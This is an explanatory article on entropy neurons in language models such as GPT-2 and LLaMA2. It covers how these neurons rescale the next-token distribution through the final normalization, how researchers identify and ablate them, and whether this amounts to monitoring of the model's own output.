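# Entropy Neurons in Language Models and Whether They Monitor the Model's Own Output Distribution

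## How a language model produces a next-token distribution, and the question about entropy neurons

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns each token in a fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next. Tokens are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the research on this subject, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. To generate text, a program picks one token from the distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again.

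Entropy neurons are a small group of units in the last layers of language models. Changing their activity makes the next-token distribution flatter or more peaked but mostly leaves the same token on top, so researchers have described them as regulators of the model's confidence. Regulating confidence might require keeping track of it, in which case part of the network would be monitoring the network's own output. Judging whether entropy neurons do this requires some knowledge of how the model produces its prediction.

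### One token position, from input to prediction

Given the text "The capital of Japan is the city of", a language model first gives each token a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small. The vector at the last position, the one for "of", passes through a stack of layers (12 in GPT-2 small, 24 in GPT-2 medium). Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. This running sum, called the residual stream, contains the starting vector plus the output of every layer so far. After the last layer, it determines the next token.

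A layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other positions: each attention head, one of several parallel units, scores the earlier tokens for their relevance to the current one and adds a weighted mix of their contents to the current position. The feed-forward part, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one position at a time and consists of a few thousand neurons. A neuron has a set of reading weights r and a set of writing weights w, each as long as the residual stream vector x. Its activation is

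n = σ(r·x + b)

where b is a constant and σ is a fixed curve that brings most negative numbers close to zero and lets large positive ones through. (Strictly, the neuron reads a normalized copy of x.) The neuron then adds n·w to the residual stream. The reading weights thus settle which inputs make the neuron fire, and the writing weights settle what its firing does.

Because every layer adds to the same vector, a researcher can stop at any point and compute the prediction the model would make if it ended there. Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, did this with the Japan sentence in GPT-2 and found that one attention block raised the probability of "Tokyo" from below 1 percent to 25 percent. Such provisional distributions are an interpretive tool, and Katz and Belinkov caution that researchers are still examining these methods. But the distributions do show that a rough version of the prediction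 exists before the last layer runs. A late neuron would have to respond to this rough version if it responded to the model's own prediction at all.

After the last layer comes the final normalization. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation:

norm(x) = (x − mean(x)) / sd(x)

(leaving out some learned constants and a tiny term that prevents division by zero). Meta's LLaMA models use a variant, RMSNorm, that skips the subtraction. With either one, doubling every number in x changes nothing downstream. Only the proportions among the vector's components survive. The unembedding matrix W then turns the normalized vector into one score per vocabulary token, z = W·norm(x). These scores are the logits, and the softmax function makes probabilities of them:

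pₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ)

where t is the token in question and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Only differences between logits count here. Adding the same number to all of them leaves every probability as it was, and a gap of 1 between two logits makes one token about 2.7 times as likely as the other.

### Entropy, temperature and calibration

Output entropy measures how spread out the resulting distribution is:

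H = −Σₜ pₜ ln pₜ

Entropy, measured here in nats, is zero when one token has all the probability. Its maximum for GPT-2 is about 10.8, when all 50,257 tokens are equally likely. Researchers commonly read low entropy as high confidence. For example, *From Meta-Thought to Execution* (2026) scores a model's confidence in a chain of calculations by the highest entropy at any of the computed numbers. But entropy is a rather blunt gauge of confidence. After "My favorite food is", it will be high in any good model because many continuations are reasonable.

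Temperature is a number T that divides all the logits before the softmax, so that exp(zₜ/T) replaces exp(zₜ). If three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, then at a temperature of 1 their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the entropy is 0.83 nats. At a temperature of 2 the probabilities become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 and the entropy rises to 1.02, while at a temperature of 0.5 the entropy falls to 0.44. The ranking of the tokens is the same in all three cases. Normally whoever runs the model sets one temperature for all tokens. An entropy neuron has a similar effect from inside the network, and its activity can differ from one token to the next.

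A model is well calibrated when its probabilities match how often its predictions are right, so 70 percent of the predictions it gives a probability of 0.7 should be correct. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that language models' token probabilities generally match the chance of being correct on question-answering tasks. Training encourages calibration because the usual loss at each position is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 nats when p is 0.5 and 4.6 nats when p is 0.01, so the model is penalized heavily for being confidently wrong. A network could reduce this loss by learning to spread its probability more evenly in situations where it tends to be wrong.

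Good calibration alone does not show that a model monitors itself. A forecaster who announces a 30 percent chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish calibration from metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well a person's or model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

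### Ablation and induction

Most of what researchers know about individual neurons comes from ablation. They replace a neuron's activation, usually with its average over many texts, run the rest of the model as before and measure what changes. For a neuron with activation n, average activation n̄ and output weight vector w, the residual stream x becomes x + (n̄ − n)·w. Ablation can miss a neuron's contribution because networks can have several redundant paths for the same computation, as Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) point out in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. A neuron whose removal changes little may therefore still contribute to the computation.

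Induction is the continuation of a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. If the text contains A followed by B, and A comes up again, the model predicts B. Attention heads called induction heads do this by attending from the second A to the token that followed the first one. Ordinary writing often repeats sequences, such as a person's full name, and the next token during a repeat is often close to certain. This makes induction convenient for studying confidence.

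### How the neurons came to light

Katz and Belinkov came across these neurons while testing a tool that draws a model's computation as a graph. In its output for GPT-2 medium, they kept seeing neurons that were always active. Over 100 factual prompts, each of the last six layers had at least one neuron that ranked among the 100 most active of 4,096 more than 85 percent of the time. These neurons had exceptionally large output weights, but passing those weights through the unembedding and the softmax gave a nearly uniform distribution over tokens. Katz and Belinkov called them regularization neurons and guessed that they add a sort of constant bias to the residual stream. They did not test this guess with interventions or connect the neurons to the entropy of the model's output.

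Gurnee and colleagues found the same kind of neuron in January 2024 by a different method. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so a neuron that still has large weights at the end is presumably useful to the model. They therefore examined the neurons with the largest weights in a retrained GPT-2 medium. Most were uninteresting, but the fifteenth largest, neuron 945 in the final layer, affected the logits more evenly than any other neuron in the model. Raising every logit by the same amount doesn't change the softmax output, so the neuron's direct influence on the prediction was close to zero. Since it would be odd for a neuron with such large weights to do nothing, they forced its activation to higher values and compared it with 20 randomly chosen neurons from the last two layers. The divisor in the final normalization rose steeply and the entropy of the output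 rose with it, while the rank of the true next token barely changed. Gurnee and colleagues named it an entropy neuron and likened its effect to raising the temperature. One layer earlier they found a neuron that writes in nearly the opposite direction and lowers the entropy.

They acknowledged that setting a neuron's activation to a chosen value shows what the neuron can do, but not whether it does so on ordinary text. They also noticed cases in which raising the activation lowered the entropy.

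In June 2024, Stolfo and colleagues explained how entropy neurons work and studied them on ordinary text. They found that these neurons write mostly into the effective null space, the directions of the residual stream that the unembedding multiplies by almost zero, and affect the output through the final normalization. They reported such neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. They also described token frequency neurons, which move the output toward or away from the overall frequencies of tokens in the training text. Wes Gurnee and Yonatan Belinkov were among the coauthors, so this work is more a continuation of the earlier two studies than an outside check on them.

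In later work, *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that ablating the top three entropy neurons in GPT-2 medium changes the entropy far more than it changes the loss. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) ablates entropy neurons in several other models to study how they affect whether a model answers from its context or from what it learned in training.

### Representing one's own states, and regulating them

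How these neurons affect the output is fairly well settled. Whether this counts as self-monitoring depends on two distinctions, one from philosophy and one from psychology.

A first-order representation is an internal state that stands for something in the world or, in a language model, in the text. A higher-order representation stands for another of the system's own states. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, Peter Carruthers and Rocco Gennaro illustrate the difference with the philosopher David Armstrong's example of an absent-minded driver who "comes to" after some miles of daydreaming. The driver must have been seeing the road, or the car would have crashed, so the driver had first-order representations of bends and obstacles. But the driver wasn't aware of seeing them, and that awareness would have been a higher-order representation.

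The current distinction between monitoring and control comes from Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*. They divide a cognitive system into an object level that carries out the task and a meta-level that holds a model of the object level. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta-level, and control is the meta-level's influence on the object level. For example, a student preparing for an exam monitors her learning when she notices that she hasn't understood a chapter, and controls it when she rereads the chapter (Koriat 2007 also uses this example).

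Poor monitoring can still guide behavior. In one of Nelson's experiments, students were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall it, and they later recalled 49 percent of the items. Monitoring and control can also occur separately. Nelson and Narens describe one mechanism that acts on the object level without feedback from it, and a "spylike" one that receives information from the object level but does not influence it. Entropy neurons clearly exert something like control, since they change the next-token distribution, but it is unclear whether they receive feedback from it.

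Research on confidence uses the similar terms "first-order" and "second-order" in a slightly different sense. In an example from *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), answering a quiz question is a first-order process, and the feeling of confidence in the answer comes from a second-order one. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) applies the terms to the source of the confidence signal. On a first-order account, confidence is a direct readout of the signal that produced the answer. On a second-order account, a distinct computation evaluates the answer, partly on other evidence, and can therefore catch a mistake after the fact. A plain readout of token probabilities would be first-order in this sense but might still be a higher-order representation, because it would represent the model's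 own output.

The philosophical distinction matters because it plays a role in theories of consciousness. Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious when its subject is aware of being in it, and they explain that awareness as a further state directed at the first. *Higher-order theories of consciousness* (Weisberg and Rosenthal, 2025) presents this as an elaboration of common sense. One list of consciousness indicators for AI systems already uses the idea. Its HOT-3 indicator, as *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) explains it, requires agency that rests on a general system for forming beliefs and selecting actions, regulated by metacognitive monitoring. An entropy neuron could at most be relevant to the monitoring part. It is still a natural candidate because researchers already describe it as regulating confidence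 and can inspect every weight that feeds it.

Whether entropy neurons monitor the model's output distribution breaks down into three questions, and a yes to one leaves the next open.

A neuron's activity carries information about the model's own next-token distribution if knowing the activation would help someone guess how spread out that distribution is. Two things complicate the test. First, the neuron fires before the final distribution exists, so it can respond only to a provisional one, and because its firing changes the entropy, part of any correlation with the final entropy is the neuron's own effect. Second, the neuron might respond to some feature of the text that happens to go with easy prediction. For example, repeated text is easy to predict, so a neuron that fired on repetition would track low entropy without being sensitive to the prediction itself.

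Even if an entropy neuron's activity carries information about the model's output distribution, it may not represent that distribution. The wear on a car's tires carries information about how far the car has traveled, but the odometer represents the distance because, unlike tire wear, it has the function of tracking distance and can give a wrong reading. A case for representation in entropy neurons would have to show that they have the function of tracking the output distribution and that their activity can misrepresent it.

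If entropy neurons do represent the next-token distribution, it is a further question whether that is a metacognitive or higher-order state. An odometer registers a fact about its own car, but we don't call that self-awareness, partly because mileage is not itself a representation. The next-token distribution plausibly is one, since it serves as the model's estimate of how the text will continue, so an entropy neuron would be a stronger candidate than an odometer. How much stronger depends on what else theories of these states require, and the requirements for metacognition are unsettled. Liu and colleagues find no agreed definition of the term for language models, and list uses that range from evaluating one's competence on the basis of internal representations to a model simply revising its own answers.

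## How writing into ignored directions flattens or sharpens the distribution

Entropy neurons can change a model's confidence without favoring any token because the final normalization rescales the residual stream vector based on its total length, including its components in directions that the unembedding almost ignores.

### How a longer vector flattens the distribution

Let x be the last residual stream vector at some position, leaving out the contribution of one neuron. The neuron adds n·w, its activation times its writing weights. The final normalization divides the sum by its size s, and the unembedding W turns the result into logits:

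z = W(x + n·w) / s = (Wx + n·Ww) / s, where s = |x + n·w|

The bars stand for length. (LayerNorm divides by the standard deviation, which is the length of the vector, once its mean is gone, divided by the square root of the number of components. That constant factor makes no difference here.)

For most neurons the term n·Ww does the work, by raising the scores of some tokens and lowering those of others. For an entropy neuron Ww is close to zero, so the top of the fraction stays at about Wx. The bottom still changes, because s counts length in every direction. All the logits therefore shrink or grow together:

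z(with the neuron) ≈ z(without it) / T, where T = |x + n·w| / |x|

This is the formula for temperature, with a T that depends on x and n and so takes a new value at every token.

Suppose x has a length of 10 and yields logits of 4, 2 and 0 in a three-token vocabulary. The neuron adds a component of length 17.3 that is perpendicular to x and lies in the effective null space. By Pythagoras, the new length is √(10² + 17.3²), or about 20. Layer normalization divides by this doubled length, so the logits fall to 2, 1 and 0. The probability of the top token drops from 0.87 to 0.67, and the entropy rises from 0.44 to 0.83 nats. The ranking of the tokens does not change.

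The normalized vector has a fixed length. In the example, x initially lies entirely in directions that affect the logits. After the neuron fires, the normalized vector's component in those directions is only half as long as the whole vector, and the rest of the vector lies in directions that the unembedding multiplies by almost zero.

Because perpendicular lengths combine by their squares, a small perpendicular component barely lengthens a vector. Adding a component of length 1 to a vector of length 10 makes it 10.05 long. Lengthening the vector by 10 percent takes a component of about 4.6, nearly half the original length. This helps explain the large output weights that first drew attention to these neurons in GPT-2.

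The effect on entropy also depends on the distribution that the neuron is acting on. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, give a short proof that raising the temperature always raises the entropy of a single prediction, unless all the logits are equal. The rate of increase is

dH/dT = Var(z) / T³

where Var(z) is the variance of the original logits, weighting each token by its probability at temperature T. With logits of 4, 2 and 0, stretching the vector by 10 percent adds about 0.06 nats. With logits of 10, 2 and 0, where the top token already has a probability above 0.999, the same stretch adds about 0.003 nats. So a given amount of lengthening matters a good deal when the model is undecided and hardly at all when it is nearly certain.

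Mattei and Loureiro also recall an older result about temperature scaling. If the original distribution has a single most likely token, then the rescaled distribution is the closest to it among all distributions with the same entropy as the rescaled one. Closeness is measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. A mechanism that rescales all logits equally therefore changes the model's confidence while altering the rest of the prediction as little as possible.

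If this account is right, an entropy neuron should stop working once the divisor can no longer vary. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* tests this by comparing the original GPT-2 medium with a version that has a linear step in place of LayerNorm. Ablating any of the three strongest entropy neurons increases the loss in the original model but has no effect on it in the version without LayerNorm. The effect is also weaker in a control model that was fine-tuned but kept its LayerNorm, so fine-tuning explains part of the drop, but the effect disappears completely only in the version without LayerNorm.

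The model without LayerNorm was also more confident, as expected if a flattening mechanism had stopped working. Its average output entropy was 2.53, compared with 2.86 in the original. The difference is weaker evidence than the ablations because removing normalization changes many other things in the model.

### How more activation can sharpen the distribution

In the example above the neuron's contribution was perpendicular to x. In general it isn't, because x may already have a component along w. The squared length of the sum is

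s² = |x|² + 2n(x·w) + n²|w|²

When x·w is positive, the vector gets longer as soon as the neuron fires. When x·w is negative, the neuron first cancels the component of x that points against w, so the vector gets shorter until n reaches −(x·w)/|w|². It returns to its original length at twice that activation and keeps growing after that.

The table shows one such case, where |x| = 10, |w| = 1, x·w = −6, and the logits are 4, 2 and 0 before the neuron fires.

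| Activation n | Length of the vector | Logits | Top probability | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 8 | 5, 2.5, 0 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 10 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 16.1 | 2.5, 1.2, 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The same neuron lowers the entropy at an activation of 6 and raises it at an activation of 20.

This could explain why Gurnee and colleagues sometimes saw the entropy fall as they raised the activation of their entropy neuron. They took these cases as a sign that the true mechanism might be more complicated. The formula suggests that it need not be, if x pointed against the neuron's output direction in those cases. Measuring x·w on the texts where the entropy fell would test this inference.

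The same reasoning applies to neuron 2882 in layer 22 of GPT-2 medium, which has the opposite effect. The cosine between its output weights and those of neuron 945 in layer 23 is −0.886, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. Forcing neuron 2882's activation higher shrinks the divisor and lowers the average entropy. By the formula, a neuron can shorten the vector only if the vector already points against the neuron's output weights. So on typical text, the residual stream must have a component that points against neuron 2882's output weights, and therefore roughly along neuron 945's.

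That component may come from Katz and Belinkov's always-active neurons, which they guessed add a sort of constant bias. If such a standing component exists, neuron 945 will usually lengthen the vector and neuron 2882 will usually shorten it. When neuron 2882 fires hard enough to reverse the component, more activation of neuron 945 would at first sharpen the distribution. The standing component would then explain both the opposed pair and the odd cases, though this too is an inference that goes beyond what Gurnee and colleagues tested.

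Neuron 2882 can also affect the output through layer 23. GPT-2 normalizes the residual stream before each attention block and each MLP, so whatever a neuron in layer 22 writes can alter what layer 23 computes. Stolfo and colleagues study only last-layer neurons partly because only the final normalization and the unembedding come after them.

Opposed neurons don't seem to be unique to GPT-2 medium. Gurnee and colleagues found a pair with a stronger effect in their retrained GPT-2 small. Stolfo and colleagues studied six entropy neurons in OpenAI's GPT-2 small during induction, holding each one at its average activation from before the text began to repeat. Doing this to neurons 584 and 2123 of the last layer slightly raised the entropy, so the two neurons were sharpening the distribution, at least in that setting. Entropy neurons that lower entropy are often called anti-entropy neurons, but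 the formula shows that the label depends on both the neuron and the vector its output is usually added to.

Null-space neurons can flatten the distribution without limit by lengthening x, but they can sharpen it only until they have cancelled the part of x that lies in the null space. The part that affects the logits remains. In the table, x has a null-space component of 6 and a remaining component of 8, so the vector can't get shorter than 8 and the logits can't grow by more than a quarter. For a model to sharpen its predictions this way, it therefore has to keep some length in the null space for later neurons to remove.

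A neuron also doesn't need large weights to have an effect if x already has a standing component along its output direction w. For example, if that component is 6 and w has unit length, an activation of 1 raises the squared length of x from 100 to 113, compared with 101 without the component. This may be relevant to Llama-3-8B, where *Context Copying Modulation* finds that the entropy neurons have smaller output weights than other neurons.

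This matters for self-monitoring because one entropy neuron's activation does not determine the temperature. The temperature depends on the length of what all components together have written into the null space, and on the size of the rest of the vector. Someone who knew only that a neuron had an activation of 6 could not tell whether it was raising or lowering the entropy, let alone what the entropy was.

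### Where the ignored directions come from

The derivation assumes that the unembedding has directions which it multiplies by almost zero. Researchers find them with the singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into separate stretches. For the unembedding of GPT-2 small, this gives 768 mutually perpendicular directions in the residual stream, each with a number called its singular value. A vector of length 1 along a direction produces a logit vector whose length equals that direction's singular value. A component along a direction with singular value 0.01 would therefore have to be 500 times longer than one along a direction with singular value 5 to have an effect of the same size on the logits.

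Stolfo and colleagues subtracted the mean logit effect from each column of GPT-2 small's unembedding matrix before decomposing it, so a direction that only raises all logits equally also counts as ignored. The singular values, sorted from largest to smallest, drop sharply to nearly zero around number 755, and they treated the last 12 directions as the effective null space. The six entropy neurons, which they had chosen for their large weights and even effect on the logits, write almost entirely into this space.

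GPT-2's ignored directions are surprising because the unembedding maps 768 numbers to 50,257, so every direction could have its own effect on the scores. A random matrix of this shape would stretch all 768 directions by similar amounts. The trained unembedding shrinks a dozen of them almost to zero, which leaves the model with about 1.6 percent fewer directions for encoding information about the next token.

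Stolfo and colleagues suspect that dropout is part of the reason these ignored directions exist. Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen components of a vector to zero at each step. The network can't rely on any one component, which encourages it to store the same information in more than one place. Suppose that two components of the residual stream always carry the same information and the unembedding gives them the same weights. Then only their sum affects the logits, so the unembedding ignores the direction in which one rises by as much as the other falls.

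To test whether dropout enlarges the null space, they compared two versions of Pythia 160M, a small open model, that differ only in whether training applied dropout to the residual stream. The version with dropout had lower singular values overall, and the gap was widest for the smallest ten or so. This supports the hypothesis, at least in this one pair of small models. Gurnee and colleagues also list a dropout rate of 0.1 for the GPT-2 models they studied, which is consistent with the hypothesis.

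But the comparison concerns the unembedding matrix, not the neurons that write into its null space. Stolfo and colleagues infer that entropy neurons are more common in models trained with dropout, but note that models without dropout may have them too. The influence may also run partly the other way, from the neurons to the unembedding. Once a neuron uses some directions to adjust the length of the vector, training would favor an unembedding that doesn't respond to them.

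Models use these directions for more than entropy neurons. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) studied the 5 percent of directions with the smallest singular values in Meta's LLaMA2 models, which he calls the dark subspace by analogy with dark matter. He found that they mainly serve attention sinks, though he had started with the idea that a model might use them to keep track of long-range features of a text without disturbing the next prediction.

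An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives a large share of attention for reasons unrelated to its content. Each attention head has to distribute a total weight of 1 over the tokens it can see, even when none of them is relevant. A head that puts most of its weight on the first token has little effect, provided that it copies little from there. In GPT-2 medium, Gurnee and colleagues found that the median head copies about 19 times less from the first token than from the average token.

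In LLaMA2 13B, Cancedda traced the attention sink to an early MLP that writes a very large vector at the first position, almost wholly in the dark subspace. Removing the dark part of that MLP's output damaged the model's predictions much more than removing the same number of random directions. Swapping the dark components between different texts at every position except the first avoided most of the damage, but removing them at only the first position brought it back. The dark subspace thus seems to matter mostly because of what it holds at the first token.

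The sink vector remains until the last few layers, where MLPs and attention heads erase it and write the first position's prediction instead. The rescaling argument suggests they have to erase it, because a huge vector left in the null space would make the divisor huge too, which would make the model's prediction at that position almost flat.

Cancedda tested only LLaMA2 models without instruction training, on about 13,000 tokens of text and a similar amount of code. He allows that other models may produce attention sinks differently or not need them. His dark subspace is also wider than the effective null space that Stolfo and colleagues use for LLaMA2 7B, which covers only the bottom 1 percent of directions. Still, his findings suggest that the directions a component writes into don't establish its function. A component that writes a large vector into ignored directions may be regulating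 confidence, or it may be giving attention heads a token they can attend to with little effect. Distinguishing the two requires knowing the position and layer where it writes and what changes when it is removed.

### Where the comparison with temperature breaks down

The comparison with temperature is close but not exact. One reason is that LayerNorm includes learned constants, which the derivation left out. In full, it computes

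norm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − mean(x)) / sd(x) + β

where γ and β are learned vectors and ⊙ multiplies them component by component. The factor γ is harmless, since one can treat it as part of the unembedding. But the model adds β after the division, so β contributes a fixed amount Wβ to the logits no matter how long the vector is.

Suppose the part of the logits that depends on x is 4, 1 and 0, and the fixed part adds 0, 2 and 0. The totals are 4, 3 and 0, so the first token ranks highest. If an entropy neuron doubles the length of the vector, the first part halves to 2, 0.5 and 0 while the fixed part stays the same. The totals become 2, 2.5 and 0, so the second token now ranks highest, even though the neuron wrote nothing that directly favors either token. If the vector kept growing, the distribution would approach the one given by the fixed part alone, which is not uniform here.

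Mattei and Loureiro prove a theorem about rules that multiply the logits by a matrix and add constants. Only temperature scaling, with or without an equal amount added to all logits, keeps the same top token for every possible set of logits. A rescaling that leaves a fixed bias in place is not temperature scaling, so it changes the top token for some logits. How often this happens on real text depends on how large the bias is compared with the gaps between the leading tokens' logits. LLaMA models avoid this particular problem because RMSNorm has no bias term.

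The null space is also only approximately null. Its singular values are small but not zero, and entropy neurons have large weights, so the term n·Ww never vanishes. But as n increases, s eventually increases with it, so the neuron's direct contribution to the logits levels off near Ww/|w|, which is small for a neuron that writes mostly into the null space. This can reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens but is unlikely to displace a clear favorite.

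Everything so far is about the distribution over one next token. When a model generates a text, it applies the temperature separately at each step, and Mattei and Loureiro show that raising the temperature this way can make the text as a whole less varied.

Their example has two tokens, each of which is 0 or 1. The first is 1 with a probability of 0.51. If the first is 0, the second is 1 with a probability of only 0.01. If the first is 1, the second is 1 with a probability of 0.51. At a very low temperature the model strongly favors 1 as the first token, so it often reaches the uncertain second step. Raising the temperature evens out the first choice, so the model more often reaches the branch where the second token is nearly certain. As the temperature goes from 0.1 to 0.5, the entropy over both tokens together falls from about 1.08 to 1.05 nats. It rises again at higher temperatures.

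The drop is small, and Mattei and Loureiro leave open whether anything similar matters in real language models. But an entropy neuron also acts on one token at a time. When it flattens the next-token distribution, it may lead the model into a passage where the following tokens are easy or hard to predict. So we can't infer from its effect on next-token entropy how it affects the variety of the text the model goes on to write.

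## How entropy neurons are identified and how much of their effect is rescaling

A neuron that wrote only into the effective null space could affect the output only by rescaling the logits. Real neurons write partly outside it, so researchers look for candidates by inspecting the weights, then run the model on text to measure how much of each candidate's effect is rescaling.

### Picking out candidates from the weights

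The original clue was a large weight norm |w|, the length of a neuron's output weight vector, but other neurons have large weights too. Gurnee and colleagues compared neuron activations over 100 million tokens in five copies of GPT-2 trained from different random starting points, and found that 1 to 5 percent of neurons had close counterparts in the other copies. These recurring neurons tended to have large weights, and they included neurons that respond to a particular letter or to a comma just before the current token. Identifying entropy neurons therefore requires a second measurement to separate neurons that favor particular tokens from those that favor none.

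That measurement is LogitVar:

LogitVar(w) = Varₜ( uₜ·w / (|uₜ| |w|) )

Here uₜ is the row of the unembedding matrix that produces the logit of token t, and the variance is taken over the whole vocabulary. The quantity in parentheses is the cosine between the neuron's output weights and the token's row. It is positive if the neuron's firing raises that token's logit and negative if it lowers it. An entropy neuron has nearly the same cosine for every token, whereas a neuron that promotes years and suppresses everything else has widely scattered cosines. In GPT-2 small, a random direction would have a LogitVar of at most 1/768, or about 0.0013, on average. LogitVar doesn't depend on the size of the weights because the formula divides by |w|, so researchers have to look at the norm separately. Stolfo and colleagues used LogitVar and the norm to choose their six entropy neurons in GPT-2 small.

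The third measurement, ρ (rho), uses the null space directly:

ρ = |V₀ᵀw| / |w|

The columns of V₀ are the null-space directions, so the numerator is the length of the part of w that lies in the null space. A ρ of 1 means the neuron writes only to the null space. A random direction has a ρ of about √(k/d), where k is the number of null-space directions and d is the size of the residual stream. With 12 directions out of 768, that is 0.125.

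Because ρ compares lengths rather than squared lengths, a substantial part of w can lie outside the null space even when ρ is high. If ρ is 0.9, the part outside has a length of √(1 − 0.81), or about 44 percent of the length of w. If the neuron's weights are large, that part could still raise some tokens' logits relative to others. A high ρ therefore makes it possible for rescaling to dominate but does not guarantee it.

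### Where the criteria disagree

The entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B have small output weights, so a search for neurons with unusually large ones would miss them. *Context Copying Modulation* therefore drops the output-weight norm as a criterion and relies on LogitVar and ρ. Stolfo and colleagues had in effect also dropped it for models other than GPT-2 small, where they looked for entropy neurons by ρ and by the measured effect of rescaling.

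The small output weights in Llama-3-8B may partly reflect its use of gated neurons, whose activation is the product of two separate readings of the residual stream. Doubling one set of reading weights doubles the activation, so halving the output weights at the same time leaves the neuron's contribution unchanged. The size of the output weights alone is therefore a less direct guide to a neuron's importance than it is in GPT-2. But nobody has tested this explanation, and it is also possible that the low-norm neurons in Llama-3-8B do less rescaling. *Context Copying Modulation* ablates them but does not measure how much of the effect comes through normalization.

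Researchers also disagree about where the null space begins. In GPT-2 small, Stolfo and colleagues count the last 12 directions, while *Context Copying Modulation* counts the last 40. In larger models, the two studies use the bottom 1 percent and the bottom 2.3 percent, respectively. Widening the null space can only raise a neuron's ρ, so ρ values from the two studies are not comparable. With 40 directions, even a random vector in GPT-2 small scores about 0.23.

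The number of entropy neurons in a model is also a matter of judgment. *Context Copying Modulation* selects the smallest set of neurons that clearly stand out on both measures, using a cutoff that the researchers chose by eye. This gives 12 of the 8,192 last-layer neurons in Phi-1.5, or 0.15 percent, and between 0.07 and 0.2 percent in the other four models.

The weight criteria can also pick out neurons that do no rescaling. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* ranks neurons by |w| divided by LogitVar. In GPT-2 medium, the top three are neurons 1083, 1108 and 3144 of the last layer. (Neuron 945, found by Gurnee and colleagues, is from a separately trained GPT-2 medium, so the numbers don't correspond.) The same three rank highest in the version of the model without LayerNorm, where they cannot rescale the logits. This is expected, since a short period of fine-tuning changes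 most weights very little. Low LogitVar and high ρ therefore show only that a neuron is built in a way that would let it rescale the logits, and an experiment is needed to find out whether it does.

### Freezing the normalization

Stolfo and colleagues ran that experiment by ablating each neuron twice. Both times they set its activation to its average, which changes the last residual stream vector from x to x⁻. The first time, the final normalization recomputed its divisor from x⁻, as it normally would. The second time, they kept the divisor at its value for x, so the ablation removed the neuron's direct contribution to the logits but could not change their scale.

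They recorded how far each ablation moved the loss:

TE = average of |loss(x) − loss(x⁻), divisor recomputed|

DE = average of |loss(x) − loss(x⁻), divisor frozen|

TE is the total effect and DE the direct effect. The averages for GPT-2 small cover 25,600 tokens, in 100 sequences of 256 tokens from C4, a public collection of web text. Freezing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for the six entropy neurons the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect, and for some it was only a small fraction of it.

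The quantity 1 − DE/TE is the share of a neuron's total effect that comes from rescaling. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, the second is correct, and the logits are 2, 1.1 and 0 while a neuron is firing. The loss is 1.33 nats. The neuron has doubled the length of the logit vector and also added 0.1 to the second logit directly. For simplicity, its average activation is zero, so ablation removes its contribution completely.

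- With the divisor free, the logits become 4, 2 and 0 and the loss rises to 2.14, so the total effect is 0.81.
- With the divisor frozen, they become 2, 1 and 0 and the loss rises only to 1.41, so the direct effect is 0.07.

Then 1 − DE/TE is about 0.91, meaning that 91 percent of the neuron's effect disappears when the normalization can't respond to it.

Stolfo and colleagues decided against measuring only the indirect effect, the change in loss that comes from the divisor alone, because any neuron with large weights lengthens the vector. A neuron that strongly promotes one token could therefore have a large indirect effect as well as a large direct one. A score based on the ratio of DE to TE is low for such a neuron.

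The ratio does not divide the effect exactly into two parts, because the loss does not respond linearly to the logits. It is negative when freezing the divisor makes the effect larger, which can happen if a neuron raises the correct token's logit but also flattens the distribution, so that the two changes partly cancel. The ratio also does not measure the size of the effect, so a neuron that barely affects the loss can score 0.9. Because both effects are averages of absolute changes, neither shows whether the neuron makes predictions better or worse.

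The freezing test supports using ρ to find entropy neurons. In GPT-2 small, the last-layer neurons with the highest ρ also had the highest 1 − DE/TE. In LLaMA2 7B, which uses RMSNorm, the same procedure again found a distinct group of neurons that stood out on both measures.

### How the share varies across models

Stolfo and colleagues repeated the test in seven models, with less text for the larger ones. They give these approximate shares for the entropy neurons' total effect that runs through the normalization:

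| Model | Tokens | Share through normalization |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 25,600 | about 80% |
| GPT-2 medium | 12,800 | no separate figure |
| Phi-2 | 12,800 | about 80% |
| LLaMA2 7B | 7,680 | about 80% |
| Pythia 410M | 25,600 | 30–40% |
| Pythia 1B | not stated | 30–40% |
| Gemma 2B | 7,680 | 30–40% |

In Pythia and Gemma, most of these neurons' effect on the loss remains when the divisor is held fixed, so most of it must come from raising some logits relative to others. The comparison with temperature therefore fits them less well, and the name "entropy neuron" covers neurons that work rather differently in different models. A neuron with 35 percent of its effect due to rescaling may still change the entropy, but it also has considerable influence over which tokens gain or lose probability.

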